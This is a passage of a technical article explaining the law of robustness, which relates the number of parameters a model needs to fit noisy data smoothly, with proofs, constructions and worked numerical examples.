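# The law of robustness: how many parameters a smooth fit to noisy data requires

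## Fitting data, smoothness and the size of a network

The law of robustness is a family of theorems about how large a model must be to fit noisy data with a smooth function. About n adjustable numbers are enough to fit n data points. If small changes in the input must cause only small changes in the output, the model needs about nd adjustable numbers, where d is the number of coordinates in each input. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured this for two-layer neural networks in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020), and Bubeck and Sellke proved a general version in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021).

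For a photograph, d is many thousands, so the extra factor is large. Bubeck and Sellke offered the theorem as a partial explanation of why deep learning works with far more parameters than data points. They also drew a stronger conclusion, that scale is necessary for robustness, meaning resistance to inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause errors. The theorem itself concerns smoothness, and how far it supports that conclusion depends on its assumptions about the data, the noise in the labels and the parameters.

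### Models, parameters and training error

A parametrized model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Fixing their values gives a function f that turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into an output. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs at n example inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are close to the known answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, called labels. The training error is the average squared difference between outputs and labels, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. A model interpolates the data if its training error is zero or almost zero.

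The simplest neural network that matters here has two layers:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Each of the m terms is a neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the d input coordinates, adds an offset $b_j$ and applies a fixed function ψ, the activation, which is usually the ReLU, ψ(t) = max(t, 0). The network then adds up the m results with weights $a_j$. Each neuron has d input weights, one offset and one output weight, so the network has m(d + 2) parameters, or about md when d is large.

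The running example is a set of n = 10,000 points in d = 100 dimensions, each chosen at random on the sphere of radius 1 and labeled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. No function could predict such labels at new points, so the whole task is memorization. Researchers call this kind of data generic. A neuron on these inputs has 102 parameters.

### Adversarial examples and the Lipschitz constant

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change to an image that would alter a trained classifier's predicted class. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different pictures. On handwritten digits, alterations averaging about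 0.06 of the pixel range reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise more than ten times as strong still left about half the digits correctly classified. The US standards institute NIST (2025) still lists defence against such inputs as an open challenge, and stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

The Lipschitz constant measures how exposed a function can be to this. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over all pairs of inputs:

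$$L=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

where the bars in the denominator stand for ordinary straight-line distance. With L = 2, a change of length 0.1 moves the output by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Suppose a classifier uses only the sign of f, and f equals +1 at some training point. To flip the answer an attacker has to push the output down to zero, and that takes a change of length at least 1/L, which is 0.5 when L = 2 and 0.01 when L = 100. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) has the general form of this guarantee: no adversarial example exists closer than the classifier's margin divided by L.

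A small Lipschitz constant L guarantees robustness, but a large L does not rule it out. L is the function's steepest slope anywhere, including where no data fall, so a function can have a huge L and still be nearly flat around every real input. For this reason the blog post *Paper Analysis* (2023), a commentary on the 2021 theorem, calls the step from a large Lipschitz constant to a lack of robustness tenuous. The law of robustness is a lower bound on L, so when it forces L to be large, it removes the guarantee but does not produce an adversarial example.

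### How many parameters a fit takes

Each training point imposes one equation, $f(x_i)=y_i$, and each parameter is one unknown. Solving n equations generally takes n unknowns, just as a polynomial needs n coefficients to pass through n given points. A smooth formula with p parameters cannot fit arbitrary real labels if p is less than n, because as the parameters vary, the list of its n outputs traces out a surface of at most p dimensions, which misses almost all of the n-dimensional space of possible label lists.

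For a two-layer network with md parameters, this count suggests that n/d neurons might be enough, one for every d data points. They are, up to a constant. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, give short proofs, building on a construction that Eric Baum published in 1988. They assume only that the points are in general position, meaning that no flat (d − 1)-dimensional hyperplane contains more than d of them. The construction goes like this:

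1. Pick any d of the points and pass a hyperplane through them. By assumption it misses all the others.
2. Use four ReLU neurons to build a function that is zero except in a thin slab around the hyperplane, and linear inside the slab.
3. Choose the d coefficients of the linear part so that the function takes the right labels at the d chosen points. This is d equations in d unknowns.
4. Make the slab thin enough to exclude every other data point, then repeat with the next d points and add everything up.

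The total is 4⌈n/d⌉ neurons for arbitrary real labels, or 400 in the running example. Baum's original version, for two-valued labels and neurons that switch abruptly from 0 to 1, needs only n/d + 3 neurons, or 103 neurons and about 10,500 parameters for the 10,000 points.

A model's memory capacity is the largest n for which it can interpolate n generic input-output pairs. *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations* (2024) collects proofs that two-layer networks with a wide range of activations have a capacity of at least about their number of parameters. Capacity tracks the number of parameters more consistently than the number of neurons. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) surveys earlier results showing that, with two hidden layers, about √n neurons can memorize n points, but the number of parameters is still proportional to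 n.

Most neural networks in practical use are overparameterized, meaning that they have more parameters than data points, often many times more. Part of the reason is that training does not find the solutions that would let a smaller network fit the data. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how much data a network fits under ordinary training. They trained each network on a small sample and, whenever it reached perfect training accuracy, retrained it from scratch on a larger sample, until it failed. On synthetic images with random labels, networks fitted significantly fewer images than they had parameters, although the number grew roughly in proportion to network size. (With the true labels, convolutional networks, a type designed for images, fitted more images than they had parameters, because true labels follow patterns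 that these networks learn easily.) So some of the extra parameters make up for imperfect training. The law of robustness gives a separate reason that better training cannot remove, because no training method can find a small smooth fit where none exists.

Baum's construction is far from smooth. In the running example, each hyperplane passes through 100 points and has the other 9,900 on both sides of it. The nearest of these is typically at a distance of order 1/(n√d), or about 0.00001. The slab has to be thinner than that, so the output must go from zero to ±1 and back within a distance of 0.00001. The slopes are therefore of order 100,000, which makes the corresponding guarantee against adversarial changes worthless.

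### Why a smooth fit exists at all

Nothing in the data forces slopes like these. Random points in high dimension lie far apart. For two points on the unit sphere,

$$\|x-x'\|^2 = 2-2\,x\cdot x',$$

and the product x·x′ of two random points is typically of size 1/√d, or 0.1 in the running example. A typical pair is therefore about √2 ≈ 1.4 apart. There are some 50 million pairs to consider, and a few will be unusually close, but even the closest pair of all sits at a distance of about 1. The steepest slope anyone needs is then the difference between the labels divided by that distance, roughly 2/1 = 2. Low dimension is different. Put the same 10,000 points on a circle and neighbours are on average 0.0006 apart, so joining a +1 to a −1 next door takes a slope in the thousands.

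So far this concerns only the training points, but f has to be defined everywhere. By Kirszbraun's extension theorem, if a function on some set of points never changes faster than a rate L between any two of them, it can be extended to the whole space without exceeding L. There is therefore a function on all of 100-dimensional space that fits all 10,000 labelled points and has L of about 2.

Photographs are also well separated, although they are far from random points on a sphere. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the gap between classes in four standard image collections, taking the largest difference in any one pixel value as the distance. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, while published attacks usually change pixels by at most 0.031. The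 other collections are also well separated, except for a few duplicated or badly labelled images. When two classes lie at least 2r apart, Yang and colleagues classify a point x using its distance from the negative class minus its distance from the positive class, divided by 2r. This function has slope at most 1/r and classifies correctly everywhere within r of the data. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict.

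All of this is about existence, and it leaves open how many parameters the function needs. Writing down the distance to a class requires knowing where the class is. Bubeck and Sellke give an explicit smooth fit that makes the cost visible. Centre a bump on each training point, with height 1 at the point itself and height 0 at distance 1 and beyond, multiply it by the label, and add up the bumps:

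$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, g(\|x-x_i\|).$$

If all the points are at least 1 apart, all the other bumps vanish at $x_i$, so the fit is exact. Specifying this function requires storing every training point and its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. In the running example that is 1,010,000 numbers, compared with 10,500 parameters for Baum's network.

A two-layer network can do the same with nearly the same number of parameters. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj assign one ReLU neuron, $10\,y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x-0.9)$, to each data point. It equals the label at $x_i$ and is zero outside a small cap of the sphere around $x_i$. In high dimension the caps do not overlap, so the sum fits all the labels with L at most 10. In the running example the network has 10,000 neurons and 1,020,000 parameters. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, gets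 L below 5 with two neurons per point if no product $x_i\cdot x_j$ exceeds 1/8 in absolute value. For 10,000 random points, that condition requires a dimension in the thousands.

Both of these constructions are crude. They memorize the data point by point and exploit no structure, and one might expect a cleverer model to reach the same smoothness with far fewer parameters. The law of robustness rules this out for noisy labels. In one sentence: if the inputs are well spread out in d dimensions and part of each label is noise that no function of the input can predict, then with high probability every model with p parameters of moderate size that fits n training points more closely than the noise should permit has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

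$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

In the running example nd is 1,000,000. A model with 10,000 parameters, about the minimum for fitting at all, has a floor of √100 = 10, and the floor falls to 1 only at about 1,000,000 parameters. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so the tenfold ratio between the floors is more meaningful than either value. A two-layer network with nd parameters has about n neurons, one for each data point, and up to the same factors the crude construction with caps already uses as few parameters as a smooth fit can.

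## The trade-off first conjectured for two-layer networks

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proposed the trade-off in 2020 for two-layer networks only, and counted neurons instead of parameters. They assume generic data, as in the running example, but also allow Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate, which lie very close to the sphere.

**Conjecture 1.** With high probability, every two-layer network with m neurons that fits n generic data points has

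$$L \ge c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}},$$

where c is a constant that does not depend on n, d or m. The bound is meant to hold for all weights, however large, and for any activation that is itself Lipschitz. It is also meant to hold for networks that no training method would ever find. Since a network with m neurons has p ≈ md parameters, √(n/m) is the same quantity as √(nd/p).

**Conjecture 2.** For any m between about n/d and about n, there is an activation for which some network with m neurons fits the data with L at most C√(n/m), where C is another constant. The conjecture assumes that n is at most a fixed power of d, which avoids a logarithmic factor. Networks with fewer than n/d neurons generally can't fit the data. Using more than n neurons can't reduce L by more than a constant factor, because two points with opposite labels are at most 2 apart on the sphere, so L is at least 1 for any function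 that fits the data.

In the running example, with n = 10,000 and d = 100, the smallest networks that can fit the data have about 100 neurons, and the conjectured best L is about √(10,000/100) = 10. With 1,000 neurons it is about 3.2, and with 10,000 neurons it is about 1. Halving L takes four times as many neurons. In general, the conjectured best L falls from about √d at n/d neurons to about 1 at n neurons.

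Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved Conjecture 1 only in special cases. Bubeck and Sellke's general theorem covers two-layer networks whose weights are not enormous, and in 2026 Shmalo removed the limit on the weights for ReLU networks. Both results hold up to logarithmic factors.

### How smooth a fit the constructions reach

The easiest case of Conjecture 2 has one neuron and fewer points than dimensions, with n at most a small fraction of d. Take the activation ψ(t) = t, so that f(x) = w·x, and look for the shortest vector w that satisfies $w\cdot x_i = y_i$ for every i. With the inputs as the rows of an n × d matrix X and the labels in a vector y, the solution and its squared length are

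$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}y, \qquad \|w\|^2 = y^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

The entries of $XX^\top$ are the products $x_i\cdot x_j$. The diagonal entries equal 1 and the rest are small, so the matrix is close to the identity. By a standard result on random matrices, all its eigenvalues are above 1/2, which gives ‖w‖² ≤ 2n. The steepest slope of a linear function is ‖w‖, so L ≤ √(2n). This matches the conjectured √(n/m) with m = 1, apart from the factor √2.

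No linear fit does much better. Multiplying each equation $w\cdot x_i=y_i$ by $y_i$ and adding them up gives $w\cdot\sum_i y_i x_i=n$, since every $y_i^2$ is 1. The vector $\sum_i y_i x_i$ is a sum of n nearly perpendicular unit vectors, so its length is about √n, and w must have length at least about n/√n = √n.

At the other end, with m = n, the network of caps described earlier fits the data smoothly, provided the caps do not overlap. Each neuron is active only where $x_i\cdot x$ exceeds 0.9, which is within about 26 degrees of its data point. Two caps can therefore overlap only if their centres are less than 52 degrees apart, or equivalently if $x_i\cdot x_j$ is above 0.62. In the running example the largest such product is about 0.5, so the caps do not overlap and the slope never exceeds 10.

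That 10 is the same for every n and d, and the conjectures are stated only up to such constants. But in the running example it is as large as the predicted gap between the two ends of the curve. The small network's disadvantage becomes clear only when √d is well above 10.

#### Groups of points that share a neuron

For sizes in between, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj combine the two ideas. Each neuron takes care of a group of g = n/m points:

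1. Choose g points with the same label and find the shortest w with w·x = 1 at all of them. By the linear calculation its length is at most √(2g).
2. Check the other points. A random point's product with w is typically around ‖w‖/√d, and with high probability all the other products stay below 1/2, provided g is at most a small multiple of d/log n.
3. Use the neuron 2·ReLU(w·x − 1/2). It outputs 1 at the g chosen points and 0 at all the other data points.
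4. Repeat for every group, give each neuron the sign of its group's label, and add up the m neurons.

The slope of each neuron is of order √g = √(n/m), exactly the conjectured rate. The sum is steeper, because the neurons overlap in places where there are no data. Take g groups with the same label and consider the unit vector that points along the sum of their w's. These vectors are nearly perpendicular and each has length about √g, so the unit vector has a product of about 1 with every one of them. All g neurons output about 1 there, and f reaches about g, although no label is larger than 1. L must then be of order g, not √g. The bound they prove is

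$$L \le C\,\frac{n\log d}{m}.$$

More neurons make this network smoother, but at m = n/10 its slope is of order 10, while Conjecture 2 requires about 3.2.

#### Polynomials at the minimal size

Near the minimum of n/d neurons, the grouping no longer works, and Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj use a polynomial activation, ψ(t) = t^q with q even. Their function is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)^q.$$

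At a training point $x_j$, the j-th term equals $y_j$. The other n − 1 terms have random signs and sizes of about d^(−q/2), so together they add an error of about √(n/d^q). This error is small if n is somewhat below d^q.

Written this way, f has one neuron per data point. It can be rewritten with far fewer. For q = 2 it is the quadratic form x·Mx, with $M=\sum_i y_i x_i x_i^\top$, a symmetric d × d matrix. M has d eigenvectors $v_j$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, and

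$$x\cdot Mx=\sum_{j=1}^d \lambda_j\,(v_j\cdot x)^2,$$

which is a network of d neurons, however many data points went into M. For higher q, the coefficients form a tensor, an array with q indices instead of two, and $2^q d^{q-1}$ neurons suffice. When n is close to d^q that is about n/d, the minimal size.

The slope of f is at most q times the tensor's operator norm, which for a matrix is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Because the labels are random signs, the contributions of different points largely cancel, and the norm is only about √(n/d^(q−1)), or √(n/m). So f is as smooth as Conjecture 2 requires. But the fit is only approximate, and the construction uses a factor of log n more neurons than the minimum. It also needs n close to an even power of d. The running example has n = d² exactly, which is slightly too many points, because the other terms add a typical error of 1.7 to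 labels of size 1.

Between the two ends, Conjecture 2 is still open for two-layer networks, as Shmalo notes. Bubeck and Sellke reach the whole curve, up to constants, with a different kind of function. They keep only p/n coordinates of every input and then place a bump on each point, as in their explicit smooth fit. The number of coordinates kept has to be at least of order log n, or some pairs of points will be much too close. With 250,000 parameters in the running example, each point keeps 25 of its 100 coordinates. Distances between points shrink by about half, so the bumps have to be half as wide and the slopes double, matching √(nd/p) = 2. This construction doesn't settle the conjecture, because its bumps depend on the distance to a data point, while a two-layer network is a sum of functions that each vary in a single direction.

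### The cases proved in 2020

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved Conjecture 1 with L replaced by an upper bound on it. Let a be the vector of output weights and W the m × d matrix whose rows are the $w_j$. If the activation has slope at most 1, then

$$L\le \|a\|\,\|W\|,$$

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. They show that this product is at least of order √(n/m) for networks without offsets $b_j$. The main step comes from the memorization paper by Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues. A single neuron cannot match random labels well: if its input weights have length 1, the sum of $y_i\,\psi(w\cdot x_i)$ over the data is at most of order √n. A network that fits the data has $\sum_i y_i f(x_i)=n$. Its total weight $\sum_j |a_j|\,\|w_j\|$ must therefore be at least of order √n, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total weight is at most √m‖a‖‖W‖. Dividing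 by √m gives the bound.

Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, objects that this has no bearing on Conjecture 1 itself, since ‖a‖‖W‖ is only an upper bound on L. I think the objection can be put more strongly. If two neurons have the same huge input weights and opposite output weights, they cancel completely, so ‖a‖‖W‖ is huge while the function is constant.

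The result on L itself that holds for every activation is the bound L ≥ c√(d/m), which agrees with Conjecture 1 when n is about d. The proof is short:

1. A network with m neurons depends on x only through the m numbers $w_j\cdot x$. Let P be the perpendicular projection onto the space that the vectors $w_j$ span, which has at most m dimensions. Then f(x) = f(Px).
2. Pair each point x labelled +1 with a point x′ labelled −1, and drop the few left over. The outputs differ by 2 across each pair, so 2 ≤ L‖P(x − x′)‖.
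3. Random inputs spread almost evenly over all d directions. If n ≥ d, then with high probability no direction accounts for more than about n/d of the total squared length of the differences x − x′, so no m directions account for more than about mn/d. This holds for all choices of directions at once, so it does not matter that the weights depend on the data.
4. There are about n/2 pairs, so at least one of them has ‖P(x − x′)‖² of order m/d or less. By step 2, L is at least of order √(d/m).

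The argument does not depend on the activation, which could even differ from neuron to neuron. However, the bound does not increase with more data. In the running example, 100 neurons give a bound of √(100/100) = 1, which already follows from the labels alone.

For polynomial activations of degree q, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj reach much larger n. They prove that L on the unit ball is at least of order √(n/d^(q−1)), which matches Conjecture 1 at the minimal network size when n is about d^q. The proof extends the one for linear fits. With q = 2 and no offsets, the network is a quadratic form x·Tx, where T is a matrix of rank at most m, and a perfect fit requires

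$$n=\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot Tx_i)\le m\,\|T\|\,\Big\|\sum_i y_i x_i x_i^\top\Big\|.$$

The last norm is at most of order √(n/d), so ‖T‖ and L are at least of order √(nd)/m. This exceeds √(n/m) when m is below d. With 1,000 points in 100 dimensions and 25 neurons, for example, √(nd)/m is 12.6 and √(n/m) is 6.3. Using more than d neurons doesn't help a quadratic network, since d neurons already produce every quadratic form. This is why Conjecture 2 has to allow different activations for different sizes.

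### The experiments

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj also trained networks to see whether the predicted rate appears in practice. They fitted two-layer ReLU networks to Gaussian inputs with random ±1 labels, using Adam (gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter) and batch normalization (which rescales the inputs to each neuron). They kept only the networks that had a small squared error and whose rounded outputs matched every label. For each of these, they drew 1,000 new random points and recorded the largest gradient, or steepest slope, of f at any of them.

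In one experiment, n ranged from 100 to 2,000, d from about 50 to about n, and m from about 10 to about n. Across 906 results, the largest gradient rose roughly linearly with √(n/m). The other experiment fixed n at 10,000, varied d from 10 to 5,000, and compared networks of m = n neurons with networks of m = 10n/d neurons, which is 20 neurons at d = 5,000. The largest gradient grew roughly in proportion to √d in the smaller networks and stayed roughly constant in the larger ones.

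They measured gradients at random points because computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, as Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018). The problem stays hard for networks restricted to convex functions, according to *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026). Researchers therefore bound L instead. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses gradients at sampled points as a lower bound and the product of the layers' spectral norms as an upper bound.

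The sampled value can be lower than L but never higher, because L is the largest ratio |f(x) − f(x′)|/‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of points, and the size of the gradient at x is the limit of that ratio as x′ approaches x in the steepest direction. In the running example, the sampled value would be far too low. The chance that a random point falls in any of the cap network's 10,000 caps is less than one in a trillion, so all 1,000 measured gradients would almost certainly be zero, even though the function rises from 0 to 1 near every data point. Bubeck and Sellke point out that averages have the same problem, since a function can fit the data with an exponentially small mean squared gradient.

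This error does not weaken the evidence for Conjecture 1, because the true L of each trained network is at least as large as the plotted value. The flat line for the large networks is weaker evidence, because the sample may have missed steep places. Conjecture 1 also applies to every network that fits the data, so a counterexample would be an unusually smooth small network, which ordinary training is not designed to find.

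Shmalo looked for smooth fits by adding a penalty on an upper bound for L during training. With 192 points on the sphere in 24 dimensions, the largest gradient was 5.52 for 24 neurons, 4.88 for 96 and 4.75 for 384, while √(n/m) fell from 2.83 to 1.41 to 0.71. All three gradients are above the conjectured floor, but using sixteen times as many neurons reduced the largest gradient by only 14 percent. The penalty is an imperfect stand-in for L and the training did not reach the true minimum, so smoother networks of these sizes may exist.

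## The universal theorem and its proof

The partial proofs of Conjecture 1 all rely on the form of a two-layer network, for instance on the few directions in which it can vary. The theorem Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 covers any family of functions with p parameters, including deep networks, regardless of how the functions are computed. Amin Karbasi of Yale University called the proof "very elementary" in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better*. The proof's central step is to estimate how likely a single smooth function, fixed before the data are drawn, is to fit them by chance.

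### What the theorem states

The data are n independent pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from one distribution, with labels $y_i$ between −1 and 1. The theorem has one assumption each about the parameters, the inputs and the labels.

The parameters must have bounded size, and the output must depend on them smoothly. More exactly, the parameter vectors w lie in a p-dimensional set of diameter at most W, and at every input x

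$$|f_w(x)-f_{w'}(x)|\le J\,\|w-w'\|.$$

The result depends only on the logarithms of W and J, so both can be as large as a fixed power of n and d. Some limit is necessary because a single parameter of unlimited precision could encode the whole data set in its digits.

The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function is almost constant on almost all of them. Write E f for the average of f over the input distribution. There must be a constant c such that, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

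$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate have c = 1, and the constant for the unit sphere is almost the same. With c = 1 in 100 dimensions, a function with L = 1 differs from its average by more than 0.5 on fewer than one input in 100,000. The input distribution can also be a mixture of k isoperimetric distributions, such as one for each class of image, as long as k is well below nε².

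The labels must contain noise. Let g(x) be the average label at the input x, and let z = y − g(x) be the noise in the label y. The noise level σ² is the average of z². Even g, the best possible predictor, has an expected squared error of σ² on new data.

Now fix an ε between 0 and σ². With high probability over the data, every function f in the family satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2\le\sigma^2-\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

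where the sign ≳ leaves out a constant and logarithmic factors. The conference version of 2021 has ε in place of ε/σ, which is slightly weaker because σ is at most 1.

The theorem holds for all functions in the family at once, including whichever one a training method picks after seeing the data, so it needs no assumption about training. In the running example, g is zero, σ² is 1 and an exact fit has ε = 1, so the bound becomes √(nd/p). The bound weakens quickly as the fit gets worse. A model with a training error of 0.9 on the same labels has ε = 0.1, and the number of parameters required for L = 1 falls from about nd to about nd/100.

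### One function and coin-toss labels

Bubeck and Sellke first explain the argument for exact fits to random ±1 labels, where it is easiest to follow. Take one function f with Lipschitz constant L, fixed in advance, and suppose that its average is zero or negative. To fit a point labelled +1, f has to rise at least 1 above its average there. By isoperimetry a random input allows this with probability at most

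$$2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

If the average of f is positive, the same limit applies to the points labelled −1, so for every function one of the two labels is hard to match. With L = 2, d = 100 and c = 1, the probability that f matches the hard label at a random input is at most 7 in a million.

About half of the n points carry the hard label. The inputs are independent of each other, so the probabilities multiply, and f fits all the data with a probability of at most about

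$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{nd}{4cL^2}\Big),$$

leaving out the factor 2 at each point. In the running example with L = 2 the exponent is −62,500.

This estimate needs both labels to be common. The constant function f = 1 fits the data whenever every toss comes up +1, and that happens with probability 2^(−10,000), which is tiny but far larger than e^(−62,500). The exception does no damage to the argument. Whether the tosses are lopsided depends only on the labels, so its probability counts once, however many functions are in the family. (*Paper Analysis* assumes only that each label occurs at least n/13 times, and gets 26 in place of 4.)

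For a family of N functions, all with Lipschitz constant at most L, the chance that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of the individual chances:

$$N\exp\!\Big(-\frac{nd}{4cL^2}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\log N-\frac{nd}{4cL^2}\Big).$$

If L is clearly below √(nd/(4c log N)), this is close to zero. A family that does contain a fit must therefore have L of at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{\log N}}.$$

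Here log N measures how much choice the family offers. Even a jagged fit to coin-toss labels requires log N to be at least n log 2, or about 0.7 per data point, because a fixed function matches n tosses with probability at most 2^(−n). A smooth fit requires d/(4cL²) per data point, which is 6.25 in the running example with L = 2 and 25 with L = 1. A jagged function can be near ±1 almost everywhere, so it only needs the right signs at the data points, whereas a smooth function stays near its average almost everywhere and must have its rare high and low values exactly at the data points.

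A smooth fit to noisy data needs extra parameters because of isoperimetry, which makes such a fit very unusual among smooth functions. Quanta Magazine instead attributes the extra parameters to the large distances between random points on a sphere, but those distances are what make a smooth fit possible.

### Fits that leave some error

Training rarely ends in an exact fit, and real labels are not coin tosses. To cover the general case, Bubeck and Sellke show that a model can only get below the noise level by matching some of the noise. Since $y_i = g(x_i)+z_i$, the training error of f expands into

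$$\frac1n\sum_i (f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2\;-\;\frac2n\sum_i z_i\,(f(x_i)-g(x_i))\;+\;\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2 .$$

The first sum cannot be negative, and the last is close to σ² when n is large. For the total to be σ² − ε or less, the middle sum has to make up the difference:

$$\frac1n\sum_i z_i\,(f(x_i)-g(x_i))\;\ge\;\text{about }\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Two parts of this sum contribute almost nothing. The noise has mean zero at every input, so its products with g(x) nearly cancel, leaving an amount of order 1/√n. The constant part of f adds E f times the average noise, which is also of order 1/√n. So almost all of the correlation has to come from the variation of f around its average:

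$$\frac1n\sum_i z_i\,(f(x_i)-\mathbb{E}f)\;\ge\;\text{about }\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Isoperimetry limits f(x) − E f to at most order L/√d at a typical input, and multiplying by the noise gives a term of typical size σL/√d. The n terms are independent and have mean zero, so their average is typically of size σL/√(nd). In the running example with L = 2, this average is 0.002, whereas an exact fit needs a correlation of 1.

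The probability of such a large deviation falls off like the tail of a Gaussian. For a fixed f it is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\,\text{const}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2\,nd}{\sigma^2L^2}\Big),$$

and adding up over N functions gives L of at least about (ε/σ)√(nd/log N). The 2021 version replaces the noise with its largest possible value, 2, and so has ε instead of ε/σ.

The factor d enters only where isoperimetry limits the variation of f to L/√d. If we instead use only the fact that outputs lie between −1 and 1, the average is typically of size 1/√n, so log N must be at least of order nε², whatever the slope. This extends the ordinary count of one parameter per data point to approximate fits. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves this bound with explicit constants and credits the observation to Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*.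 The 2022 paper's lower bound on L, for inputs without isoperimetry, is √(n/p).

For a mixture of k distributions, the proof needs one more step, because a smooth function can have a different average on each component, for instance near +1 on one kind of image and near −1 on another. The proof subtracts from f(x) the average of f over the component that x came from. The k averages can still correlate with the noise, since f can be slightly higher on the components where the noise happens to be positive. This correlation is of order √(k/n) and has to stay below ε, so k has to be well below nε². The 2021 theorem requires $9^4\,k\log(8k/\delta)\le n\varepsilon^2$, where δ is the probability that the theorem fails. With ten components, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, that means at least about 590,000 data points.

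### From a finite list to real parameters

A family with real parameters contains infinitely many functions, so log N is infinite and the sum over functions gives no useful bound. Rounding the parameters to a grid makes the family finite. A grid with spacing η has about W/η points on an interval of length W, and about (W/η)^p points in p dimensions. Moving the parameters by η changes the output by at most Jη at every input.

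Peter chooses η so that Jη = ε/16. Outputs and labels lie between −1 and 1, so the rounding raises the training error by at most ε/2, and a function that fitted ε below the noise level still fits ε/2 below it. (Outputs outside that range do not matter. Cutting them off at −1 and 1 brings them closer to the labels and makes no slope steeper.) The number of rounded functions is at most

$$N\le\Big(\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log N\le p\,\log\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon}.$$

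This number is a covering number, and its logarithm is p times a factor that grows only slowly with the size of the weights. Using the covering number as N in the bound for N functions gives the theorem.

Bubeck and Sellke take the grid points from the smooth functions themselves, because rounding a smooth function's parameters to an ordinary grid can produce a steep function. Two functions can be within 0.001 of each other everywhere and still have very different slopes, if one of them has small, fast ripples. Among all parameter vectors whose functions have Lipschitz constant at most L, they pick as many as possible that are at least η apart. Every other such vector is then within η of a chosen one, since otherwise they could have picked it too. The chosen functions are all smooth, so isoperimetry applies to each of them, and their number is still of the order (W/η)^p.

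### How close the bound is to the best possible

When L is about 1, the theorem is tight up to constants and logarithms. It requires about nd parameters, and the sum of bumps described earlier fits n random points with a bounded slope using n(d + 1).

For smaller p, Bubeck and Sellke match the theorem's lower bound by keeping only p/n coordinates of each input before placing the bumps. This projection shrinks a typical distance by a factor of √(p/(nd)), so the slopes grow by a factor of √(nd/p), which is the lower bound.

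The width of the bumps, though, depends on the closest pair, not a typical one. There are about n²/2 pairs, and the chance that a given pair ends up much too close falls exponentially with the number of coordinates kept, which is why the condition requires p/n to be at least of order log n. In the running example log n is 9.2, so the condition makes a large difference.

| Parameters p | Lower bound √(nd/p) | Coordinates kept | Closest pair after projection | Slope between opposite labels at that distance |
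|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | about 0.000000004 | about 500 million |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 10 | about 0.05 | about 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | about 1 | about 2 |

With a million parameters, the lower bound and the construction agree to within a factor of 2. With 100,000 they differ by more than a factor of ten, and with 10,000 the construction is useless because all the points end up on a line. The match along the curve holds for large d, where p/n can be far above log n and still far below d. With a million points in a million dimensions, for example, p/n could be 1,000 while log n is about 14.

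### The law as a bound on generalization

A model generalizes if its error on new data is close to its training error. Bubeck and Sellke point out that their proof also limits the gap between the two. It does so through the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match pure noise. Draw random signs $s_i=\pm1$ and take the average over signs and inputs of the best correlation in the family:

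$$R=\mathbb{E}\,\sup_f\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,f(x_i)\Big|.$$

The argument about correlation with the label noise applies unchanged to the signs. For inputs with isoperimetry and functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, it shows that R is at most of order L√(p/(nd)), up to logarithms and a term of order 1/√n. A standard result then turns R into a limit on the gap, valid for all functions in the family at once:

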